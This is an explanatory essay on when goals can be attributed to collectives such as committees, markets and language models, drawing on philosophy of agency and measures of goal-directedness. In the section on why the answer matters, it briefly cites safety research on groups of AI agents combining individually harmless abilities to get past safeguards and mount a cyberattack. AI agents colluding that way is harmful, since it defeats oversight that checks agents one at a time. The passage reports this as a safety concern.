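# When the Goals of a Collective Output Belong to the Whole: Votes, Markets and Language Models

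## The question and three examples

A goal attribution is a claim that a particular system has a particular goal, such as that a cat wants to get into the food cupboard or that a government wants to lower unemployment. It is less obvious what would make the second claim true, because it concerns not one animal but thousands of people, many of whom have never thought about the unemployment figures. The goal might belong to the government as a whole, or only to some of its ministers and officials. It is also possible that nobody has the goal, and that many separate acts only look purposeful when taken together.

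People make such claims all the time when they talk about what the electorate prefers or what the markets expect. Social scientists make them too. The philosopher Christian List points out in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014) that theories of the firm often treat a company as one actor with its own preferences, and that game-theoretic models of the Cold War treated whole states the same way. The same question has recently come up about language models, which are programs built from the writing of a very large number of people and whose output now reads as if they had aims.

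### A committee, a market and a language model

Suppose a three-member town committee votes on spending proposals over a year. Its *components*, the agents whose behaviour feeds into the output of the whole, are the three members. Its *output stream*, the sequence of decisions, prices or words that an observer sees, is the year's list of decisions. If the committee rejects nearly every proposal that would raise taxes, a local reporter will be tempted to write that the committee wants to keep taxes low.

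Votes become decisions through an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns the attitudes or acts of many components into one output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it as a function from votes to a decision. Write 1 for a vote in favour and −1 for a vote against. Majority rule adds up the votes and gives 1 if the total is above zero, −1 if it is below, and 0 for a tie. Dictatorship, under which the decision copies one fixed member's vote, is also an aggregation rule. Three members who each vote yes or no can produce eight combinations of votes, and if each combination can lead to a yes, a no or a tie, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. So the reporter should ask about the rule before saying what the committee wants. If tax rises need a unanimous vote, a committee in which two of the three members always favour higher taxes can still reject every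 rise.

The second example is the Iowa Presidential Election Market, which List describes. Participants buy and sell bets on the United States presidential election. A Democratic bet pays one dollar if the Democratic candidate wins and nothing otherwise. For a risk-neutral trader who gives that candidate a 60% chance, the bet is worth 60 cents on average, so it makes sense to buy below that price and sell above it. The components are the traders and the output stream is the price. In 2012, when viewers thought Barack Obama had done worse than Mitt Romney in their first televised debate, the price of the Democratic bet fell and that of the Republican bet rose. An observer who sees the price respond to news this way may be inclined to say that the market is trying to forecast the election, though the traders may only be trying to make money.

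In its basic form, a language model is a *next-token predictor*. Given the text so far, it assigns probabilities to the next piece of text (a *token*, usually a word or part of one). After "The committee voted to", it might give a high probability to "approve", a lower one to "reject" and almost none to "banana". To write, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Andreas (2022) stresses in *Language Models as Agent Models* that the people who wrote most of the training text were each pursuing some goal when they wrote it. Those writers are the components here, and the generated text is the output stream. Unlike voters or traders, they did their part before the model existed, and most did not know they were contributing to anything.

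Developers then usually train the model further with rewards, which strengthen whatever in it produced the answers that human raters or automatic checks scored highly. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that the initial training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that the later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant that chatbot users talk to. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar account, in which the Assistant is a character with specific goals, beliefs and values, aimed at helping to answer users' questions. An observer is therefore tempted to conclude that the model wants to help. This temptation seems to arise even when developers make no special effort to create it. A short article on Anthropic's *persona selection model* reports that human-like behaviour appears to be the default, and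 that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it.

### Agents, goals and preferences

List deliberately uses a minimal definition of an *agent*: a system that has beliefs and goals about its environment and can act to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. Humans, cats and dogs easily fit this definition. A thermostat might just about fit, and List accepts it as a trivial case. The definition does not require consciousness or a biological body, so robots and organised groups could in principle meet it.

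A *goal* is a state of affairs that a system tends to bring about even as conditions change, by adjusting what it does. The committee's record of low taxes is weak evidence of a goal if taxes stayed low only because nobody proposed a rise. It is stronger evidence if the committee looked for savings each time costs went up. Philosophers disagree about what else, if anything, having a goal requires.

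An agent has a *preference* when it takes one option to be more desirable, or more worth choosing, than another. Economists and decision theorists usually ask for two properties. Preferences are *complete* if the agent ranks any two options or holds them equal. They are *transitive* if an agent that finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. Completeness is the more doubtful requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether an agent should be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Whether an agent's preferences are complete also depends on what "preference" means. If the word only describes what an agent chooses, any agent that must choose automatically has complete preferences, but if it describes a judgement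 behind the choice, the agent may leave some options uncompared. This makes a committee a difficult case, because it always ends up with a decision, whether or not that decision reflects a judgement of its own.

A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes such that the system always chooses the higher-ranked available one. For a finite set of options, a ranking of this kind exists exactly when the preferences are both complete and transitive. The numbers carry no information beyond the order: if an agent prefers a high budget to a medium one and a medium one to a low one, then 3, 2 and 1 represent its preferences just as well as 100, 2 and 1. (Measuring how much more the agent likes one option than another takes further information, such as its choices between gambles.)

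*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) notes that a utility function assigning the same number to every outcome is compatible with anything a system does, so it can't be used to predict what the system will do.

### Four readings of "the group wants X"

Using these terms, we can distinguish at least four meanings of the sentence "the group wants X", and people shift between them in ordinary speech.

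On the *each-member reading*, all or most of the members want X. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, quotes an example from the philosopher John Searle. People are sitting on the grass in a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to the same shelter. Each of them intends to reach the shelter, independently of what the others intend or do. It is true that the people in the park want to reach the shelter, but this is shorthand for a list of facts, one about each person. Ludwig calls such a reading distributive. For example, "we sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us sang it.

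The runners also cause a crush under the shelter roof, which none of them need have wanted. This fits the *summed-effect reading*, on which the members' separate acts add up to X, whether or not anyone intends the total. People can easily mistake such an effect for something the group wants. Suppose each spectator in a crowd shouts for the home team, and together they drown out the referee's whistle. Some may be hoping to do that, while others are just releasing tension. A commentator who says that the crowd wants to drown out the referee is describing an effect of the shouting as an aim.

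In the second half of Searle's case, the people in the park are dancers in an outdoor ballet, and the choreography has them converge on one point. Their movements could be exactly the same as those of the people running from the rain, but their intentions differ, because each dancer means to do a part in something they are doing together. The *joint reading* is that the members have a *shared intention*, which is an intention to do something together, held by several agents who are aware of one another's part in it. Philosophers have long disputed what exactly such an intention consists of.

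On the *whole-group reading*, the group itself wants X in the same sense that a single agent does. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, gives the example of a court that believes the defendant committed the act, wants to punish such acts harshly, and so imposes a harsh sentence. That description can be appropriate even if most of the judges do not hold all of those attitudes. A *group agent* is a collective that meets the conditions for having beliefs and goals and for acting on them.

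Not everyone accepts that this last reading is ever literally true. Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, held that attributing mental states to a group is always an indirect way of attributing them to its members. Ludwig also wants to avoid positing group agents if possible, and argues that sentences about what "we" intend do not imply that such agents exist. List thinks that courts, companies and states plausibly qualify as agents, but that anyone who calls a given group an agent bears the burden of proof.

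In the running examples, the readings come to quite different claims:

| Reading | "The committee wants low taxes" | "The market wants an accurate forecast" | "The model wants to help" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member | Most members want low taxes | Most traders want the price to be accurate | Most of the writers wanted to help their readers |
| Summed effect | The votes, under the committee's rule, keep taxes low | The trades push the price towards accuracy | The writings, after training, yield helpful answers |
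| Joint | The members intend together to keep taxes low | The traders intend together to produce a forecast | The writers intended together to produce a helpful text |
| Whole group | The committee itself pursues low taxes | The market itself pursues accuracy | The model itself pursues helping |

### Goals at one level without goals at the other

Components can have goals while the whole has none. In a stampede, every person may be trying to get out, yet List thinks the best explanation treats the stampede as a catastrophic by-product of individual interactions, without positing a group agent. Even a goal that every member shares may not belong to the group. Roelofs imagines five friends who each wish they would all go out to the bar together. None of them knows that the others feel the same, so nobody suggests it and they all stay home. The friends want to go out on the each-member reading,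 but they do nothing about it as a group.

The reverse also seems possible. List observes that a state can act on beliefs its intelligence services have formed about matters most citizens have never thought about. A human being is a more extreme example, since a person can want lunch even though no particular set of neurons wants it.

Jørgensen and colleagues discuss a small artificial system whose parts have different aims from the one the whole appears to have. In *actor-critic* learning, a standard design for programs that learn from reward, one component (the actor) chooses an action, and the world returns a reward. A second component (the critic) supplies a formula that predicts the reward from the action. The actor tries to get the highest *predicted* reward, while the critic tries to make its predictions match the actual reward. Neither tries to maximise the actual reward, but the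 combined system seems to, because the critic's corrections keep moving the actor's target closer to the actual reward. Someone who listed the aims of each component separately would miss the aim that best describes what the combined system does.

### Why the answer matters

One reason is prediction. If low taxes are just the summed effect of three people's votes, replacing one member may abruptly change the committee's decisions. If the committee as a whole has the goal of low taxes, an observer should expect it to compensate, perhaps by choosing a like-minded successor or finding another route to the same result. Jørgensen and colleagues use predictive success as their test of collective agency. Their concern is safety, since several fairly simple AI systems might inadvertently form a larger agent with abilities and goals that none of them has alone. They cite work on how a group of AI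 agents might combine individually harmless abilities to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack, a danger that checking the agents one at a time would not reveal.

Blame also depends on the answer. When a stampede kills someone, careless individuals or negligent organisers may be responsible, but it makes little sense to blame the stampede. It is more plausible to blame a company itself for knowingly selling a dangerous product. When a language model gives a user harmful advice, the developers, the user and perhaps the writers whose texts it was trained on might be to blame, and it is an open question whether the model itself could be. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), treats corporate bodies and AI systems as parallel cases because both can be non-human, goal-directed agents that affect the social world, so both raise the question of whether humans are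 always responsible for what such agents do.

List asks in the same paper whether these entities could have rights and a moral status. If a firm or a program has goals of its own, someone might argue that frustrating those goals wrongs it, as frustrating a person's goals sometimes wrongs the person. That argument needs a further premise, because List's definition of an agent doesn't settle whether agents have moral standing.

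## What it takes for a system to have a goal

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets cold and off when it gets warm, so the room stays near 20°C in both January and April. If a goal is just a state that a system tends to bring about by adjusting what it does, the thermostat has one. Some philosophers accept that result, while others think a goal requires something more but disagree about what. This is easier to work out with a single device than with a committee, whose goal might really belong to one of its members.

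### Four accounts

An observer who takes Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* towards a system treats it as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. According to *interpretationism*, a system has goals when its behaviour is complex enough that beliefs and desires best explain it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), name Dennett and Donald Davidson as prominent defenders of interpretationism, and stress that on this view the system's internal workings are not directly relevant.

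Robert Stalnaker defines a desire as a tendency to do whatever would produce a certain result, provided that one's beliefs are correct. (*AI Wellbeing* (2025) classifies his view as *dispositionalism*, which is closely related to interpretationism.) He defines belief in terms of desire in the same way, so an observer has to attribute the two together. A man who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may expect sunshine and want to look respectable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this problem is manageable with animals. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what an animal wants, and an observer can then infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, the desires and the beliefs are both uncertain.

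Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that goals exist in behaviour and not only in the eye of the beholder. His example is a printed picture of 900 dots. Each of its ten rows alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, making five black bars, and random noise then flips some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message gives the rule and lists the exceptions, but the list grows with the noise until the message is no shorter than 900 bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found that description. Beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour in this sense, and they can be real while leaving a lot unpredicted. In chess, Dennett notes, treating the opponent as rational usually eliminates only ninety per cent of the legal moves.

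List and Philip Pettit, who co-developed a theory of group agency, require more structure. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, makes List's definition of an agent more precise by replacing beliefs with representational states, which encode how things are, and goals with motivational states, which encode how the agent would like them to be. This is a form of *functionalism*, in which anything that does the job of such a state counts as one, whether it consists of neurons, circuits or the minutes of a meeting. In practice, functionalists often rely on the same evidence as interpretationists. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is at least good evidence that it is an agent. For a functionalist, however, this evidence could be misleading.

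*Representationalism*, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, is stricter. It holds that a system wants something only if it has an inner state that represents that thing and plays the right part in causing its behaviour. Altering that state should change the behaviour to match. Dennett's well-known counterexample is a chess program that a rival designer criticised for thinking it should get its queen out early. The description was useful to an opponent, but no line of the program contained that rule.

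On *selection accounts*, a system's goals depend more on its history than on its present structure. Ruth Millikan and others hold that a state's function is whatever explains why natural selection preserved it. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of toads, whose perceptual states fire in response to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these states were better at hunting flies, so the states' function is to detect such objects. By the same reasoning, a system has the goal of producing a result if some process shaped it because it produced that result. A system can therefore fail to achieve its goal, just as a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training a language model is similar enough to evolution to count, because it retains the settings that reduce prediction error. They doubt it matters that mutations are random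 while training adjustments are not.

### A thermostat and a table of conversations

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine to distinguish what a system does from how it does it. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. When the user types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next line from it. The list would be far too long for anyone to build, but finite. Block concluded that the machine would converse as well as a person but have no intelligence at all.

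Now suppose the programmers include only conversations in which the machine's side tries to persuade the user to give blood. If the user is afraid of needles, the next line is reassuring, and if the user is busy, it suggests an evening appointment.

| Account | What a goal requires | Thermostat | Block's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Beliefs and desires best explain the behaviour | Disputed | Yes |
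| Functionalism | States that register how things are, states that set how they should be, and action based on both | Yes, trivially | Probably not |
| Representationalism | An inner state encodes the goal and causes the behaviour | Only on a relaxed version | No |
| Selection | Some process shaped the system to produce the result | Yes, through its designers | Yes, through its programmers |

Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards thermostats. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett objects, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, that explanations in terms of wants should unify behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different stimuli, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. A thermostat's behaviour all comes from one mechanism, such as a metal strip that bends as the room cools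 and closes a switch. Once we know about the strip, saying that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20°C explains very little more.

A thermostat's strip registers the temperature and its dial sets the target, which is enough for List's definition. It may also be enough for a less strict representationalist, because the dial's position encodes 20°C and turning it changes what the thermostat does. Fodor also wanted inner states to combine in something like reasoning, which doesn't happen in a thermostat.

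Block's machine, by contrast, has a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, because "It wants the user to give blood" is vastly shorter than the list of conversations. But the only thing that changes inside the machine is its place in the list. No single state encodes the aim, so someone would have to rewrite the conversations one at a time to make the machine recruit for the army instead. On a selection account, the machine does have a goal, because the programmers chose each line for its persuasive effect, though the goal may then seem to be really theirs.

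Cases like this are rare. A system of manageable size that copes with situations nobody prepared it for must have some internal process that works out how to respond, so on most of these accounts flexible behaviour is usually decent evidence of a goal. The evidence is weaker when somebody could have stored the answers in advance.

### Goals that explain nothing

A goal that fits a system's behaviour is too easy to find, because a constant utility function fits anything the system does. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) connects this to a classic result in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. The result is that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any decisions.

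Banning constant functions doesn't help much. Suppose a function scores the town committee's actual list of decisions for the year as 1 and every other possible list as 0. The committee has maximised this function. By the same reasoning, a rock has the goal of rolling downhill or, as Abel and colleagues suggest, of convincing everyone who looks at it that it is a rock.

A claim that a system has a goal is only worth making if it could turn out to be false. If costs rose and a committee raised taxes without first looking for savings, that would be evidence against the claim that it wants low taxes. Nothing could count as evidence against the claim that the committee wanted exactly the decisions it made.

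Dennett's criterion rules out such made-to-measure goals, because a utility function that singles out one list of decisions takes about as long to write down as the list itself, so it compresses nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues instead require a *non-trivial* agent to behave differently in at least two settings. This excludes the rock, but it still allows a system that changes its behaviour for no reason and has a constant utility function, so it is not enough by itself.

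### Changing the consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if a change in the effects of its actions would lead it to change its *policy*, the rule by which it selects actions. A rock of the right size can block a pipe very well, but it is not an agent by this test because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it sets off to the left.

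Suppose experimenters swap the two probabilities, so that the cheese is usually on the left. A mouse that wants cheese, and has had time to learn about the change, will start going left. It should also switch if they instead keep the cheese usually on the right but make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. A mouse that just has a habit of going right will carry on as before in both cases.

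The thermostat fails this test. If someone converts the heater into a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They take the same view of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and generally won't adapt. A language model may be an exception, since it can respond to corrections within a conversation while its weights stay fixed. Kenton and colleagues' view is close to a selection account, with an experimental test added. It assigns the goal to the thermostat and its design process together, rather than to the thermostat alone.

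Kenton and colleagues can also use the test to separate an aim from a side effect. A program that recommends articles may shift its readers' opinions. To remove any incentive to do that, its designers might reward it for clicks predicted by a model of the reader, not for actual clicks. But if they built this model from data on how past readers behaved, a change in how articles influence people would alter the predictions, and so the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a program can still be influencing its readers in a goal-directed way.

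### Counting the evidence in bits

A yes-or-no test leaves out how strongly the behaviour points to a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use Dennett's idea to measure this. They calculate how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming it pursues a given utility function U than by guessing at random.

Someone who pursues U may be good or bad at it, so the assumption does not lead to a single prediction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a family of predictions, one for each value of a "rationality" number β. For a single choice, the predicted probability of action d in situation s is

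p_β(d | s) = exp(β·U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′, s)),

where U(d, s) is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. When β is zero every action is equally likely, and as β rises the better actions become more likely. Among all the policies that do equally well by U, this one is the most random, so it builds in no further assumptions. If there are n actions, the *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of the system is

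MEG = max over β of the average of [log p_β(d | s) − log(1/n)],

with the average taken over what the system actually does. For a series of decisions, the terms for each decision are added together before averaging.

Suppose the cheese is equally often on the left and on the right, and a mouse that can see it heads towards it 90% of the time. With the best value of β, the predicted probabilities are 0.9 for going towards the cheese and 0.1 for going away. Using logarithms to base 2, this prediction scores 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47 on average, while a coin-toss prediction scores −1. The difference, about 0.53 bits per decision, is the mouse's MEG. The MEG would be zero at 50% and 1 bit at 100%, the maximum for a two-way choice. For 80%, MacDermott and colleagues get 0.19 in natural logarithms, which is 0.28 bits.

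A mouse that always turns right scores zero, though its behaviour is perfectly predictable, because it finds the cheese only half the time and no value of β predicts its turns better than guessing. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because the measure does not distinguish between pursuing an outcome and avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a minus sign for results worse than chance could fix this.

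They also tried the measure in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a target area without going over a cliff. An optimal agent's score fell as they made the target larger. This makes sense, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that the agent was trying to succeed.

An observer who chooses the variables badly can still invent a goal to fit the behaviour. If U can depend on the actions themselves, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining U over something else, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For the same reason, they think it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text. The score also reflects only the situations the system actually meets, so it cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that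 follows a smell that has so far always come from cheese. Calculating the score requires trying out different policies in the same environment, which is easy in a simulation but hard with an electorate.

### Tests on language models

A mouse with poor eyesight would get a low MEG however much it wanted cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate motivation from ability. They compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of the abilities it has:

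goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

For example, suppose stacking two blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower on average, and a model using its full ability would build a 17 cm tower. If the model actually builds a 16.5 cm tower, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks. They ran each model 30 times on each task. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, but the model was not given their heights. It could measure them any number of times, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. To find out how well each model could measure, the researchers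 also had it estimate the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of how tall its towers would be if it measured as well in the tower task.

In the other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, build those towers as well as plan them, and do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. In the building task, the simulator replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

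No model appeared fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that it is uncertain whether they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and started building anyway.

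Ability was a poor guide to goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement that someone else had specified, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but the encouragement did not bring it up to its full ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

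Because the prompt states the goal, Everitt and colleagues don't have to infer a model's goals and beliefs at the same time. A low score could still mean either that the model is only weakly directed at the stated goal or that it is also pursuing another one, such as finishing quickly or keeping its answers short, which developers may have trained it to do. They acknowledge this and claim only to measure how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. The models they tested are now old, and they left out the "thinking" models of the time, which kept inventing the simulator's replies, so the method will probably stay useful longer than the scores.

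*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds a test of whether the behaviour survives changes in the environment. The agent performed well when the researchers altered the environment without making the task harder, and when it had to achieve intermediate goals along the way. It was sensitive to the difficulty of the task, which may only reflect limited ability, and to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. The second result is harder to reconcile with having a goal, because an agent with a firm goal should ignore something that merely resembles its target.

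The same study also uses *probes*, small programs that try to read specific information from a network's internal activity, to test whether information about the goal is present before and after the model reasons. This evidence only partly addresses the representationalist's condition. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but showing that it causes the behaviour takes a further experiment.

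### Where to draw the boundary

Before applying any of these tests, somebody has to decide what the system is, what counts as its actions and which outcomes to look at. Abel and colleagues argue that whether something is an agent always depends on a set of such choices, which they call a *reference frame*. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it.

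They then argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice. The boundary of a person holding a stick may be the hand or the tip of the stick, depending on the activity. Kenton and colleagues say that their method finds agents only relative to the variables in the causal model. Whether a goal is meaningful depends on the principle used to discard trivial goals. A fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

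Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work. They seem to be right that the choices are unavoidable, but it is less clear that the choices are arbitrary, as they also say. Speed is relative to a frame too, but whether a car is doing 50 relative to the road is a plain matter of fact, and for most purposes the road is obviously the right frame. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as a possible way to select frames, which would leave much less room for arbitrary choices.

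The earlier examples also differ in how much the frame matters. We can draw the mouse's boundary at its skin, or around its brain so that its legs belong to the environment, and either way it changes direction when the cheese moves. The rock in the pipe is part of an agent only if we include a plumber who picked it for its size. The thermostat is an agent only together with its designers. We can be more confident in an attribution that holds under many reasonable frames, as the mouse's does, than in one that depends on a single choice. Exact scores are more fragile. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG can change when an observer records the same outcome in finer steps.

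Supporters of *enactivism*, which grounds agency in the organisation of living things, would reject the first step of the argument. Fourie explains that they think an agent marks itself off from its surroundings and does not need an observer to define its boundary. A cell, for example, maintains its own membrane. Abel and colleagues take most of their conditions from a definition in this tradition, but they treat the boundary as a matter of choice, which enactivists deny. If the enactivists are right, there is a fact about where a mouse ends. But this helps little with committees, markets and computer programs, because they do not produce their own membranes as a cell does.

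A sensible rule is to draw the smallest boundary that contains whatever does the adjusting. Larger boundaries would pass the same tests, but only by including parts that make no difference. Suppose someone claims that the town committee keeps taxes low in order to save residents money. The national government then starts to fine towns with low taxes and collects the fines from residents, so low taxes now cost them more. If the three members respond by raising taxes, the committee is doing the adjusting, which supports the claim about its goal. If the members keep taxes low, but the residents vote them out and elect people who raise taxes, the goal of saving residents money belongs to a larger system that includes both the committee and the voters.

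## Shared intention and what its absence shows

Residents who vote out a committee for keeping taxes low may each have a different reason. One is angry about the fines, another dislikes the chairman, and a third always votes for the challenger. Someone might argue that the group therefore can't have a goal of its own, because a collective has a goal only if its members share an intention.

This reasoning is valid. If its premises were true, no market would be trying to forecast anything, and a language model could not get a goal from a crowd of writers who never agreed on one. But we can't judge the premises without knowing what a shared intention is, and philosophers have defined it in at least four ways.

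### Four accounts of a shared intention

Suppose Ana and Ben are carrying a heavy table upstairs. Each intends to lift, but so do two strangers moving their own boxes up the same staircase. Accounts of shared intention differ over what Ana and Ben have that the strangers lack.

Michael Bratman, in work from the early 1990s, builds a shared intention out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. On this account, Ana and Ben share an intention to carry the table upstairs if:

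1. Ana intends that they carry it upstairs, and Ben intends that they do so too.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of plans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge: each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Two plans mesh if some way of doing the job fits both, so Ana's and Ben's plans don't mesh if she insists on the back stairs and he insists on the front. Shussett's encyclopedia entry, *Group Agency*, stresses that the intentions need only mesh, not match, so Ana can help out of friendship while Ben does it for the money. The second condition excludes force. If Ben plans to drag both the table and a protesting Ana up the stairs, he does not intend that they get there because of her intention. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, sets out a similar definition used by List and Pettit. Each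 member intends that they together promote some purpose and intends to do a part in it, the members form these intentions because they believe the others have formed similar ones, and all are aware of this.

John Searle thinks that no combination of individual intentions is enough for a shared intention. In his example, the graduates of a business school all believe that people help humanity most by pursuing their own interests. Each therefore intends to help humanity by being selfish, and each knows that the others intend the same. They are not cooperating, but they would be if they had made a pact on graduation day to help humanity in this way, even if they then behaved identically. Searle concludes that the pact involves a distinct attitude, a *we-intention*, which can't be broken down into "I intend" plus beliefs about other people. This attitude is still in one person's head, and Ana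 could have it even if she were only hallucinating Ben. Searle rules out any mind beyond those of the individuals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains. The example is not conclusive against Bratman, because graduates without a pact do not intend to succeed by way of one another's intentions, as his second condition requires.

Margaret Gilbert starts from what people owe each other. If two people are walking together and one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Gilbert explains this by a *joint commitment*, which the two create by showing each other that they are ready to be bound, and which neither can cancel alone. The commitment makes them what Gilbert calls a plural subject, and it does not depend on their private intentions. If Ana and Ben have both secretly decided to give up at the landing, Gilbert's view implies that they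 still share the intention to carry the table all the way up, while on Bratman's view they no longer share it.

Ludwig thinks shared intention doesn't require a plural subject. When Ana and Ben carry the table upstairs, the table's going up is one event with two agents, and the pair is not a third agent. They share an intention if each intends to help bring that event about by following a plan, and the plan is the same for both. Ludwig also allows that people can do something together without intending to, as motorists do when their cars pollute a city.

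### What "no shared intention" rules out

A shared intention requires several conditions, so a group can fail to have a shared intention in several ways. The five friends who each secretly wished they could all go to the bar fail Bratman's third condition, because none of them knew what the others wanted. Two movers who insist on different staircases fail the second, and the strangers with their boxes fail the first. For Gilbert, people might meet all three conditions and still not be committed to one another. The absence of a shared intention is therefore weak evidence about what a group's members want or know.

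The absence of shared intention rules out the joint reading of "the group wants X". This can matter because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, laws that everyone establishes by acting together have a different status from laws that one person imposes. But most members may still want X, and their separate acts may still produce X. The whole-group reading also remains possible unless a further argument ties the goals of a whole to the intentions of its members. The four accounts don't contain such an argument, because they describe what it takes for people to intend something together, and a group might get its goals in another way.

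People also say "no shared intent" about quite different situations. Sometimes the members have *conflicting aims*. Two chess players each want the other to lose, but they intend to play a game together, and Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, counts playing chess and even quarreling as things people do jointly. The town committee may be similar, since its members can disagree about every tax and still share an intention to run the town by voting. If so, the argument's second premise is false, because the members do share an intention, though not one about taxes.

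In other cases the members have *unrelated aims*. One trader on the Iowa market wants to make money, another enjoys betting, and a third is insuring against a result that would be bad for business. None of them needs to care what the others want. But they all know that they and others are trading, and probably that their trades move the price.

The most extreme case is *ignorance*, where people don't know that they are contributing to anything. Townsend describes a television station that asks a small sample of viewers whether it should drop one of its programmes to show Olympic diving. The viewers know that they are answering questions, but they have no common purpose and don't know about one another's part in the survey. Most of the people whose writing was used to train a language model didn't even know that they were contributing. Traders who learned that their trades added up to a forecast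 might decide to work on it together, but people who don't know that they are contributing can't form a shared intention about the result.

### Neurons and bees

If the argument's first premise applied to every collective, it would imply that people have no goals. Neurons have no intentions to share, but a person made of them still has goals. Someone defending the premise should therefore restrict it to collectives whose components are agents. Honeybees are a good test of the restricted premise, because a single bee looks for food, avoids danger and finds its way home, which is enough to make it an agent by List's definition.

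When a honeybee colony outgrows its nest, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers. They hang in a cluster from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow to live in. A scout that finds one comes back and performs a waggle dance. Other scouts can work out where to go from the dance's angle and length. The better the site, the more circuits the scout dances. Some of the bees that follow the dance inspect the site themselves and then dance for it too. A scout dances less after each return trip, so support for a poor site tends to die out.

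The biologists Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman reported a test of this process in 2001. On an island off the coast of Maine with few natural nest sites, they offered each of five swarms a choice of five nest boxes. One box held 40 litres, about the size honeybees prefer, and the other four held 15 litres, which is cramped but habitable. Four of the five swarms chose the large box. Five trials are not many, but if the swarms had picked at random, the chance of at least four choosing the large box would have been below 1%.

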